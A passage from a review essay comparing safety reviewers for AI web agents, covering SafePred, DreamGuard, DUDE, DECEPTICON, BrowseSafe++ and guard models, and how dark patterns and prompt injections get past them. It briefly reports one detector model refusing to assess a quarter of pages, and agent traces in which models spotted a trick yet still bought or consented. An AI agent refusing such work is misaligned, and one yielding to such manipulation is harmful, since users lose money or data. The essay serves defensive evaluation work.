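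Long-term prediction should help most when harm is delayed, but WASP's injections do their harm quickly. Chen and colleagues therefore selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, such as insecure code or changed file permissions. Without a reviewer, the agent complied with policy on 41 of them, which left little room for improvement. With SafePred, it complied on all 44.

The 35% completion rate that Chen and colleagues give for these tasks appears to be wrong. It is the same as their figure for all of OS-Harm, and their results for the remaining tasks imply that the agent completed 11 of these 44 (25%) with SafePred. It completed 10 with no reviewer and 3 with HarmonyGuard. SafePred seems to have avoided the drop in completed tasks that HarmonyGuard caused, but to have improved very little on having no reviewer.

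SafePred nearly doubled the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and roughly tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard was just as slow. With SafePred-8B, a smaller world model trained to imitate larger ones, the agent complied on 94% of OS-Harm tasks, but the model's training examples also came from OS-Harm.

### DreamGuard: predicting in numbers

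*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a reviewer designed to predict consequences fast enough to run before every action. It makes its predictions without describing the future in words. A language model first converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network then updates a fixed-size summary of the whole run, so the reviewer never has to reread earlier steps.

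The network uses this summary and the proposed action to predict the next state. Two other components score the predicted state. The immediate-hazard score, $p_t^{\text{haz}}$, estimates whether the action would cause harm now. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run so far is heading towards a harmful step.

To train the second score, Lin and colleagues gave earlier steps a target that falls with their distance from the first harmful action, at step $t^{\text{haz}}$:

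$$y_t = e^{-(t^{\text{haz}} - t - 1)/1.5}$$

The target is 1 for the step just before the harm, about 0.51 for the step before that, about 0.26 for the one before that, and 0 for all earlier steps. The network can therefore learn to raise its score gradually, before any single action is harmful.

Because early signs are weak, DreamGuard averages the prefix-risk scores in two ways. One average, $p_t^{\text{ema}}$, retains some influence from the whole run, and the other, $p_t^{\text{win}}$, covers only the last few steps. It combines them with the immediate score using a rule called noisy-or:

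$$S_t = 1 - (1 - w_1p_t^{\text{haz}})(1 - w_2p_t^{\text{ema}})(1 - w_3p_t^{\text{win}})$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ control how much each score counts. If all three were 1, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would combine to $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.66$, so several weak signs can add up to a strong one. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score is high enough, holds it if the combined score is high enough, and otherwise lets it go ahead.

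Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. They took the highest score from each run and chose a threshold that only a set share of those runs would exceed. This limits false alarms per task, which matter more to a user than false alarms per step because a single alarm interrupts the task.

DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up over several steps, and its thresholds were reused on three other benchmarks. All four concern agents that use software tools, and none covers shopping websites or dark patterns. The table gives the share of unsafe runs in which each reviewer intervened at least once and, in brackets, the share of safe runs it interrupted.

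| Benchmark | DreamGuard | SafePred, as run by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% (3.7%) | 37.0% (44.4%) |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% (29.4%) | 33.5% (5.1%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% (13.6%) | 37.5% (1.2%) |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% (9.8%) | 14.7% (30.8%) |

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds. The SafetyDrift result warrants some caution because DreamGuard trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard interrupted nearly three in ten safe runs on AgentDojo, which it had not trained on.

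It also gave much less warning on ASSE-Security than on SafetyDrift. On SafetyDrift, it intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8%, so most of its interventions came at the harmful step or later.

SafePred performed much worse in these tests than in those its developers reported. Lin and colleagues had to adapt it to agents and benchmarks it wasn't designed for, and they were testing it as a rival to their own system, so their results may understate what it can do. Still, they suggest that SafePred's success on WASP doesn't carry over easily to other settings.

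A live test used 100 ASSE-Security cases, with GPT-5.1 as the agent and simulated tools. Without a reviewer, the agent stayed safe in 9 of 48 unsafe cases and completed 49 of 52 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. This is a large improvement in safety with two fewer harmless tasks completed, but 13 unsafe cases still got past the reviewer.

### How much the prediction contributes

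A reviewer that predicts consequences could make an agent safer because its predictions are right, or merely because it interrupts the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). In November 2026, they tested SafePred-style prediction with four newer models on office-type digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

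In one condition, the agent could consult a world model but was free to ignore its advice. On the digital tasks, this lowered the safety score for two of the four agents and raised it slightly for the others. In a stricter condition, the reviewer checked the agent's actions and could block them. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100. Each pair gives the result without prediction, then with the stricter check.

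| Agent on digital tasks | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

The stricter check made all four agents safer on these tasks but used about six times as many tokens. On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

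Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to Qwen. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the risk verdicts, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the verdicts, so that the reviewer blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky, the safety score reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to do harm, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that a reviewer can predict the consequences of an action.

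They also replaced the prediction with the real outcome, by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reporting what happened. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, slightly below the 85.1 it reached with ordinary predictions. Unsafe outcomes still occurred later in the tasks, so knowing the effect of the next action was not enough to keep the whole run safe. Predicting further ahead is harder. In tests on recorded runs, several models recognised far fewer risky actions when judging actions beyond the next one, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

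A correct prediction about a purchase can also omit the fact that matters. A world model might correctly predict that "Place order" will lead to a confirmation page for the kettle, but this wouldn't help the user unless the prediction also included the $8 warranty. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem with SafeWebWorld, which evaluates world models on web actions that may need the user's authorisation. The world model has to predict both the future page and the evidence needed for a policy decision on whether to execute the action, ask the user or block it.

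## Recognising a manipulative page or a deceptive click

A reviewer can look for the manipulation itself instead of predicting what a click will do. It can check the whole page or only the element that the agent is about to click. DECEPTICON (Cuvin et al.) provides evidence on whole-page checks by measuring how often language models spot dark patterns separately from how often agents fall for them.

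### DECEPTICON's tasks, agents and people

Google's Gemini models generated the websites, such as shops and booking sites, for 600 of DECEPTICON's 700 tasks. An AI agent added a dark pattern based on documented examples to each site, and another agent attempted the task. Human reviewers then checked that the pattern worked and that the task was still possible, and discarded almost 70% of the candidates.

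The other 100 tasks use archived copies of real websites. A classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash searched for likely dark patterns, and people confirmed what it found. These tasks may be easier for a reviewer because they leave out any pattern the classifier missed.

Each generated task also has a control version without the dark pattern. On these versions, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks, and the unwanted outcome never occurred. When the pattern was present, it succeeded 59.6% to 78.5% of the time, depending on the agent. Cuvin and colleagues also recruited 200 people and gave them the same instructions, without mentioning dark patterns. The patterns succeeded in 31% of the participants' attempts. On the real-world tasks, the rates were 55% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people.

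The gap between people and agents was widest for social proof, which worked on people in 17.7% of attempts and on agents in 60% to 94.1%. People were most susceptible to sneaking, which worked on them in 54.5% of attempts and slightly less often on one agent, built on OpenAI's o3.

Some agents failed because they never noticed the manipulative pattern, such as a donation the site had added to the cart. Others noticed the site's claims and believed them. One agent chose an air fryer because the site said its price had fallen from $1,669.99 to $882.90, although the rival model also cost $882.90.

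Agents that recognised a trick did not always avoid it. A site asked one agent, "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information with third parties?" The agent identified the double negative as deceptive and worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but it still decided to answer yes.

Longer reasoning could also undo a correct judgement. With a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed an urgent pop-up for one air fryer, dismissed it as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With about 16,000 tokens, it closed the same pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a good product, and chose the promoted air fryer.

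Even an obvious hint in a site's address made little difference to GLM-4.5V, an open model. Dark patterns succeeded in 65% of its tasks when the address contained the words "evil website trying to trick you", and in 66.7% when it looked like an ordinary shop's address.

### How often models spot the pattern

For the detector study, Cuvin and colleagues gave four models the information an agent would receive, including the screenshot, the page text and the web address. Each model had to say whether the page contained a dark pattern and which element was responsible, or reply that it had found none. The researchers used two measures:

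- Detection accuracy is the share of steps at which the model correctly reports that a dark pattern is present and names its category.
- The task detection rate is the share of tasks containing a dark pattern in which the model correctly identifies one at least once.

Suppose a false countdown stays on the screen for four steps. A model that identifies it only at the first step is right at one step in four, but the task still counts as detected.

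| Model | Tasks detected | Steps labelled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 39% |

GPT-4o identified a pattern in more tasks than any other model but was right at only about a third of steps, so it often missed a pattern or gave it the wrong category. GPT-5 was much more consistent. Depending on the model, 27% to 37% of the tasks had no correct identification at any step.

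The step figures may understate how useful the models would be as reviewers, because a step counts only if the model also gets the category right. A model that labels a false countdown as misdirection instead of urgency gets no credit, even though it has found something the agent should ignore. The task figures may overstate the models' usefulness, because a model doesn't have to identify the pattern before the agent acts on it. A detection after the harmful click would apparently count.

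A larger problem is that the study gives no false alarm rate on clean pages. A model that reported dark patterns nearly everywhere could do well on both measures and still be useless as a reviewer. DECEPTICON's control pages would have allowed the researchers to check this. (The detection rates also played no part in their test of agents that received warnings, which assumed a perfect detector.)

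### False alarms on clean pages

Detectors that audit websites have had to handle legitimate pages as well as manipulative ones. The detector in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026), which collects pages with a crawler, had a precision of 91% and a recall of 88%. Its false alarms included assertive but legitimate pop-ups and cookie banners. It tended to miss dark patterns that appeared only several clicks into a site, beyond the crawler's reach.

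DPGuard (2025) uses a vision-language model to look for dark patterns in static screenshots. Shi, Sun and colleagues, a team that overlaps with DPGuard's, built DPAgent to find designs that push people into giving up personal data (*What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, 2026). They argue that such designs often appear only during a sign-up or a change of settings, so DPAgent sends a browsing agent through realistic tasks and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to examine the agent's screenshots.

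DPGuard's prompts describe each pattern using only its classification scheme, whereas DPAgent's prompts also use examples that five experts selected. DPAgent scored 0.82 out of 1 on micro-F1, which pools the results for all the patterns instead of averaging each pattern's score.

These detectors don't compare the page with what a particular user wants. That is fine for an audit, but it would limit their use in reviewing an agent's actions. For example, a warning about a pre-ticked warranty is helpful if the user wants only a kettle, but a nuisance if they asked for the warranty.

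*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on a larger set of pages that included clean ones, though the test was for prompt injection. It paired each of 38,675 pages containing an injection with a copy without it. Most of the injections came from real websites that a browser agent had visited. Because the two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, a detector cannot score well just by learning which kinds of page tend to contain attacks.

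The table gives results for pages supplied as HTML, the code that defines a web page. The recall figures are estimated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates and the fact that half the pages contained an injection.

| Detector | Recall (approx.) | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, counting refusals as flags | 94% | 23.6% |
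| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

GPT-6 Astra caught many more injections than Claude Opus 5.5, but it also flagged about one clean page in seven. An agent that opened 20 clean pages during a task would receive about three false warnings. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess at least a quarter of the pages. Its false alarm rate on the rest was 6.5%.

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, on other pairs from the same collection, rewarding it for scoring the attacked page higher than its clean copy. It did less well when the pages were in other text formats, with false alarm rates of 5.8% and 7.4%.

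All the recall figures are probably somewhat high. GPT-5.5 and two other models voted on which pages contained an injection, and the researchers kept only pages that got at least four of six votes. The test therefore leaves out injections that all three models tended to miss.

No published study appears to have tested GPT-6 Astra or the newer Claude models on detecting dark patterns, so DECEPTICON's rates for older models may be out of date. The injection results don't show how well the newer models detect dark patterns, because honest shops also use countdowns, recommended extras and large buttons. A test of this could use DECEPTICON's generated tasks paired with their controls.

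### DUDE: judging one click

A reviewer could avoid some false alarms by ignoring the rest of the page and judging only the click that the agent proposes. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, took this approach in DUDE, which they published in May 2026. Its evaluator is a vision-language model that performs the function

$$\mathcal{E}(I, P, C) \rightarrow (\hat{L}, \gamma)$$

Here $I$ is a screenshot, $P$ is the user's task and $C$ gives the coordinates of the click. The evaluator outputs a label $\hat{L}$, which is 1 for a legitimate click, 0 for an ineffective one and −1 for a deceptive one. It also outputs its confidence, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. DUDE allows the click only if the label is 1. Otherwise the agent has to abandon it and try something else.

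The correct label, $L$, depends on where the click lands. Annotators drew a box around the element the task requires and, on deceptive pages, a second box around the deceptive element. A click in the first box is legitimate, a click in the second is deceptive, and a click anywhere else is ineffective.

Zhang and colleagues trained the evaluator by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. The reward is

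$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } \hat{L} = L \\ -\alpha \, \omega \, \gamma & \text{if } \hat{L} \neq L \end{cases}$$

The weight $\omega$ makes some errors more costly than others:

- Rejecting a legitimate click has a weight of 1.
- Labelling an ineffective click legitimate or deceptive has a weight of $1 + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the screenshot covered by the region the evaluator wrongly chose.
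- Approving a deceptive click as legitimate has a weight of 10.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and the evaluator is 0.8 confident, it gains 0.8 for a correct label, loses 0.8 for rejecting a legitimate click and loses 8 for approving a deceptive one.

This makes the evaluator cautious. Suppose it has ruled out every label for a click except legitimate and deceptive, and assigns probability $p$ to deceptive. With $\alpha$ again at 1, the expected reward per unit of confidence is $(1-p) - 10p$ for approving the click and $p - (1-p)$ for rejecting it as deceptive. These are equal at $p = 2/13$, so the evaluator does better to reject any click with more than about a 15% probability of being deceptive. If both errors had a weight of 1, the threshold would be 50%.

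The other factor, $\alpha$, is meant to soften the penalty in ambiguous cases, such as a click near the edge of a region. As published, however, the formula seems to do the opposite:

$$\alpha = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{1}{(d+\epsilon)(S_L/S_I)}, \alpha_{\min}, \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the click to the edge of the region the evaluator chose, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $S_L/S_I$ is the correct region's share of the screenshot. The clip function keeps the result between fixed limits. A click closer to the edge gets a larger $\alpha$ and a larger penalty. Removing $\alpha$ made the evaluator worse, so the formula may contain a misprint.

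In a second stage, another model analyses the evaluator's mistakes and writes guidance for its prompt. The evaluator then retries the failed cases, along with some it had already got right, so that a new rule doesn't cause errors on those. One resulting rule is not to assume that a pre-ticked box is in the user's favour. Another is to close pop-ups as soon as they appear, which could be a problem when the pop-up is a legitimate part of the task.

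The training and test cases come from RUC, the team's collection of 1,407 annotated screenshots, 910 of normal pages and 497 of deceptive ones. The team took 200 of the deceptive examples from real websites and generated the rest. The deceptive elements cover 2.1% of the screenshot on average, compared with 0.8% for the correct elements, so an evaluator could do fairly well just by flagging large elements.

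### What DUDE's results show

The evaluator approved 9.75% of deceptive clicks with the full reward and 27.53% without the severity weighting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weighting is the most important part of the reward. It clearly helped within the full reward, but a much simpler reward based only on confidence, which presumably also lacked the weighting, did only slightly worse, with an approval rate of 12.37%.

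The evaluator's "pass rate" was 55.9%, but the researchers don't define the term. If it means the share of clicks that the evaluator labelled correctly, about 44% of its labels were wrong. The researchers also don't report how many legitimate clicks it rejected, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

They then tested DUDE with three agents on 200 tasks. The table gives the results with the larger of two evaluators. An agent counted as deceived if it clicked a deceptive element or followed a deceptive instruction.

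| Agent | Deceived, without → with DUDE | Completed, without → with DUDE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% → 0.5% | 6.5% → 63.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% → 1.5% | 9.5% → 60.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% → 1.5% | 43.5% → 58.0% |

Only UI-TARS was deceived often enough for a reviewer to make much difference. Without DUDE, Qwen was deceived in only four tasks and GLM in only eight, mainly because they seldom clicked anything useful. GLM failed about 86.5% of its tasks by clicking outside both the correct and deceptive boxes. Much of DUDE's benefit for these two agents came from telling them they had missed, so that they tried again.

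For UI-TARS, the fall from 47 deceived tasks to 3 is much stronger evidence that DUDE can stop deceptive clicks. With the smaller evaluator, UI-TARS was never deceived, but it completed only 35.5% of tasks, fewer than with no reviewer.

The rates without DUDE are much lower than DECEPTICON's. Zhang and colleagues explain that RUC aims to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, and that an agent that quickly finds the right button may never touch the trap. They also give inconsistent figures for the test, stating a limit of three steps per task but reporting averages above 25 steps for two of the agents without DUDE.

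With Qwen as the agent, the trained evaluator without the written guidance surprisingly raised the deception rate from 2% to 5.5%, and the guidance without the training raised it to 4.5%. Together they reduced it to zero. The researchers argue that the guidance keeps the evaluator from being overconfident, while the training helps it apply the guidance to complicated pages. A simpler explanation for the increases is that each stage made Qwen better at clicking buttons, including deceptive ones. The numbers are also small, since 5.5% is 11 tasks.

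The guidance can be added to other models without retraining them, but it is less effective that way. With a commercial model as the evaluator, it lowered the deception rate from 25% to 19.4%. On two other benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that the second stage alone did little or nothing to stop dark patterns.

Zhang and colleagues tested DUDE only on static screenshots, not on fully interactive websites. Its labelling scheme also has a flaw that better training wouldn't fix. In the kettle example, the correct label for "Place order" would be "legitimate" even with an unwanted warranty in the cart, because the task requires that element.

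### Patterns spread over several pages

A dark pattern may be impossible to recognise from one page because it consists of missing or contradictory information elsewhere on the site. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested whether an agent built on GPT-5 could find such patterns. The agent visited the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law gives people the right to ask what information these companies hold about them. The agent followed each site's procedure for requesting this information, stopped before submitting the request, and reported which of eight dark patterns it had found.

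The researchers measured the agent's accuracy on 100 of the sites, which people had labelled by hand. The labels involved judgement. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 on the first 20 sites (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and, after discussing their differences, 0.74 on the next 20. One of them then labelled the other 60 alone.

Sun and colleagues tried four prompts, each adding to the one before. The false alarm rates in the table are estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

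| Prompt | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate (approx.) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Definitions of the patterns | 60.1% | 61.0% | 23% |
| Plus the role of an auditor | 73.3% | 49.9% | 42% |
| Plus example cases | 74.0% | 79.9% | 11% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 88.0% | 6% |

Telling the agent to act as an auditor made it find more dark patterns, but it also reported many that weren't there. Adding example cases removed most of these false alarms and hardly changed recall. The further improvement from step-by-step reasoning was not statistically significant.

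Many of the examples came from the 100 sites that the researchers tested the agent on. They removed details that would identify a company, but the agent may still have had an advantage that it would lack on unfamiliar sites.

With the best prompt, the agent did well on patterns visible on a single page. It found 90.9% of cases in which a site added unnecessary steps, and every case in which something more prominent drew attention away from the control the user needed. It found only 40.5% of cases of hidden information, such as a section on California privacy rights that left out a request method that the site mentioned elsewhere.

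The published accuracy figures imply that the annotators found hidden information on about 45% of the sites where the agent completed the procedure, while the agent reported it on about 21% of them. The agent also reported hidden information on 21% of the sites without human labels, so the true share there may be about twice as high.

Sun and colleagues trace some of these misses to links that look like ordinary text and to sections the agent never expanded. Detecting other patterns requires comparing instructions from several pages, and the researchers suspect that the agent had lost details from the earlier ones. The agent also had trouble judging whether a requirement was proportionate. Asking for government identification, for example, might be a reasonable protection against fraud or an excessive obstacle, depending on the request.

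These results cover only sites where the agent completed the procedure. The browsing software reported success on 95% of the 100 labelled sites, but the researchers checked and found the figure was 87%. On the remaining 356 sites, the figure was 79%. Software failures and security barriers, such as tests that block bots, caused just over half of the incomplete runs. The team ran the agent once on each site, so the study doesn't show whether the agent would give the same labels a second time.

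The auditing agent also had better conditions than most reviewers would. Its only task was to look for dark patterns, it used about 287,000 tokens per site (roughly $0.52), and it could open any page or section that seemed relevant. A reviewer attached to a shopping agent usually receives only what that agent has opened, so it would probably miss even more of the information a site hides.

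## Why a deceptive flow can pass as ordinary interaction

A reviewer may miss a deceptive flow for several reasons. The agent's click may be right while the state of the site is wrong. The reviewer may label each action separately, mistake manipulation for ordinary sales talk, or work from a list of harms that leaves out unwanted purchases. The user's request may be too vague to show whether they wanted an extra. Researchers have tested the effect of web state on deceptive shopping tasks. The other explanations are based on definitions, published category lists or the behaviour of agents.

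### A correct click in the wrong web state

The unwanted warranty is the example around which Yang and colleagues built their account of deceptive interfaces in September 2026. They separate two judgements that are easy to run together:

- An action is task-valid if it is consistent with completing the user's task.
- A consequence is unauthorised if it includes an outcome that the user's task does not support.

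If the agent clicks "Place order" when the cart holds only the $35 kettle, it buys what the user wanted. If the cart also holds the $8 warranty, the click still serves the task, but it also buys something the user didn't authorise. A reviewer that checks only whether the click serves the task will correctly find that it does in both cases, and so will approve both.

An agent can cause an unauthorised consequence by leaving a setting unchanged. Yang and colleagues' prompt for judging consequences counts leaving a pre-ticked option in place and failing to opt out, but not effects that still need a separate later action. Putting the kettle in the cart is acceptable even if the site adds the warranty at that moment, because the agent can still remove the warranty. The unauthorised consequence comes from the click that places the order, which is "Checkout" in the researchers' example but would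 be "Place order" on a site where "Checkout" only opens the next page.

The best evidence comes from WebDecept, a benchmark of 45 shopping tasks. Yang and colleagues ran it under seven deceptive scenarios, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, and compared their own defence, which corrects the web state, with several others. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 45, in which the deception succeeded. The page warning comes from a model that looks for dark patterns on the current page. DUDE was tested with its written guidance but without its trained evaluator.

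| Scenario | No defence | Page warning | DUDE | SafePred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pop-up on leaving or at checkout | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Discount banner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pop-up tailored to the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banner tailored to the task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donation added to the cart | 37 | 13 | 37 | 39 |
| Price changed in the cart | 39 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| Fake page in place of the real next step | 39 | 22 | 37 | 38 |

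The agent almost never fell for pop-ups and banners, which try to attract a click. It usually paid the donation, which required no clicks beyond those needed for the purchase. DUDE judges the click and SafePred predicts its effects, but neither reduced the number of donations. The page warning did much better, perhaps because a model looking at the whole page can flag the cart's contents, whereas a model judging the click on "Checkout" would have to reject a step that the purchase needs.

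Across all seven scenarios, the warning cut deceptive outcomes from 118 to 39, but the number of tasks completed safely rose only from 90 to 93. Most of the reduction in deceptive outcomes came from tasks being left unfinished.

These figures measure what happened to the order, not what each reviewer decided. Both DUDE and SafePred can hold back an action, so they probably approved most of the harmful clicks, but the agent could also have repeated a click after a rejection. Yang and colleagues also adapted these rival systems to the benchmark themselves. The fake next step, where the click itself was wrong, worked about as often as the donation, so web state is not the only reason these reviewers fail.

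There is much less data on the warranty than on the donation. The warranty appears in five single-pattern tasks in TrickyArena, the team's other benchmark. The undefended agent bought it in only one of the five, and the agent also bought it in one with the page warning or DUDE. With SafePred, it bought none.

There is also little evidence that reviewers fail because the relevant state has scrolled out of view or was set several pages earlier. When Yang and colleagues removed the record of earlier pages from their defence, deceptive outcomes on TrickyArena's 88 single-pattern tasks rose only from 4 to 5. Safe completions fell from 75 to 68, mostly because the agent left more tasks unfinished.

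### Labels for one action at a time

A reviewer that gives each action its own risk label may find nothing seriously wrong until payment. Here is how the kettle purchase would probably look under WebGuard's definitions:

| Step | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Follow a link to the kettle | SAFE |
| Add the kettle to the cart, where the site adds a warranty | LOW |
| Click "Checkout" to open the next page | LOW |
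| Tick a box to confirm having read the terms | SAFE |
| Click "Place order" | HIGH |

If the user had set the agent to pause only at HIGH, it would run uninterrupted until the last click. The labels would be the same in an honest shop that added no warranty, so even a reviewer that reproduced WebGuard's labels perfectly couldn't tell the two shops apart. Better training would not help, because the function Zheng and colleagues defined doesn't include the user's task, and they prompt the model to ignore what an action might contribute to later steps.

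Deceptive flows that never reach a payment could be even harder to detect. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user asks for the date of their last flu shot, and the agent, on its way to the record, is about to accept an unrelated, broad consent covering the user's health data. This kind of consent deception succeeded in all six of TrickyArena's single-pattern tasks, both without a defence and with each of the page warning, DUDE and SafePred. A reviewer that generalised from WebGuard's passport form, where ticking the notice box is SAFE, could approve a similar-looking box whose consent takes effect immediately.

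This explanation follows from WebGuard's definitions, but nobody seems to have tested it by labelling each step of a set of deceptive flows. The WebDecept results also suggest that looking further ahead is not enough. SafePred looks ahead to the rest of the task but still didn't reduce the number of donations, and a forecast that covers the whole purchase can still omit what is in the cart.

It is not a mistake to pass the early steps, because following the link and filling the cart have no unauthorised consequence under Yang and colleagues' definition. Labelling each action separately becomes a problem at the final click. Judging that click requires the user's request and the full contents of the order, but the reviewer has only a general rule about purchases.

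### Manipulation in ordinary sales language

Honest and dishonest shops use many of the same phrases. "Special offer", "only 3 left" and "most popular" can accompany a real discount or an invented one, so a reviewer may treat them as a normal part of a shopping page.

Cuvin and colleagues published a trace in which an agent noticed an element meant to steer it and judged the element harmless. The agent was shopping for wireless headphones and found two models, one of which cost $135 and had a "Special Offer!" tag. The agent described the tag as "already a red flag for a good deal", concluded that the special offer was the best choice, and clicked to see the product.

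The trace is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because it records the reasoning of the agent being protected. Cuvin and colleagues assumed a perfect detector in this experiment, so they always gave the agent a warning about the right category of dark pattern. The trace shows that a language model can treat sales language as useful information even after a warning. A reviewer might make the same mistake, especially since the researchers tested the same four models as agents and as detectors, but they did not publish the detectors' reasoning.

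Two other agents with warnings came closer to recognising the problem. One was buying a vinyl cutter when a "HOT DEAL!" pop-up appeared. It identified the pop-up as a classic pressured sales tactic and considered looking for alternatives, but decided to add the promoted machine to the cart because it fitted the description and might save money. The other was buying a router when it reached a page of terms and conditions. It saw a close button that would have taken it past the page, but assumed it had to accept the terms to reach the checkout. Accepting terms is so common in online shopping that the agent didn't question whether this shop required it.

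The results by category support this explanation less well. With a warning, urgency patterns succeeded less than 20% as often as they did without a defence, and social proof less than half as often. These categories depend most on familiar sales talk, which agents can often discount once something identifies it. Misdirection was harder to counter. Agents that received a specific warning did worse on it than agents whose prompt contained general advice about dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues suggest that misleading information is hard to distinguish from the site's own content.

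All of this concerns how agents respond to a warning. To test the explanation on reviewers, researchers would need detection rates for each category, but Cuvin and colleagues report only each model's overall rate.

### Guard models with no category for an unwanted purchase

If a developer reuses a general guard model built to moderate conversations, the model's list of harms may not include anything like an unwanted subscription.

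Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists the model's fourteen categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the model, says the list is based on a safety taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta added code interpreter abuse to cover cases where a model calls tools.

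None of the fourteen categories covers buying something the user didn't ask for. The non-violent crimes category might cover a site that commits outright fraud, and the privacy category might cover some unwanted data sharing. But a pre-ticked warranty with a clearly displayed price may involve neither fraud nor unwanted data sharing.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also sorts unsafe content into set categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models that used Qwen3Guard, gives violent acts and non-violent illegal acts as examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model can also label content "controversial" if it is not explicitly harmful but could be risky depending on the context. The model is instructed to assess the user's last query or the assistant's last response. A shop's order page is neither, so those instructions don't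 cover a warranty on that page, even though "controversial" might seem to suit something that some buyers want and others don't. The messages the model would assess, such as "Buy me a kettle" and "I'll place the order now", are harmless.

Llama Guard's prompt still accepts custom category descriptions, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, so developers can partly close the gap by describing unrequested purchases there. Qwen3Guard has no such option, according to the comparison of monitors for AI agents in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026).

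A new category would help only if the model also received the contents of the order. Pramod and colleagues found that both guard models take input as a conversation that alternates between user and assistant. Llama Guard 4 returns an error for any other format, and Qwen3Guard silently drops tool messages. If a developer supplied web pages as tool messages, Qwen3Guard would classify the purchase without receiving the order summary. Pramod and colleagues avoided this by moving the tool messages into the user's turns.

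The researchers did not test dark patterns, but they did test prompt injections, another threat for which they say the guard models have no category. Both models did worse on these than on harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts. To check whether their rearranged conversations caused the drop, the researchers gave each message its own turn in a sample of 300 injection runs. The guard models then did slightly worse, so the rearrangement probably wasn't the cause. A missing category is a reasonable explanation, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

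The problem is also limited to general guard models, because reviewers built for web agents, such as DUDE and Chrome's critic, don't depend on a list of harmful subjects.

### Requests that leave the extras open

Whether a consequence is unauthorised depends on what the user's request supports, and people rarely list everything they don't want. "Buy a grey kettle for under $40" leaves open whether the user would like a warranty, faster delivery or the shop's newsletter. The price limit happens to rule out the $8 warranty on a $35 kettle, because the total would be $43. If the kettle had cost $30, the total would have been $38, and the request would not have shown whether the user wanted the warranty.

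Cuvin and colleagues dealt with this by considering what most users would want. If a user asks for a bouquet and the site adds a vase, they count buying the vase as a success for the dark pattern. That rule seems right for a benchmark, where the researchers also control what the site does. A reviewer working for a particular person has less information, since some people who order flowers would want a vase.

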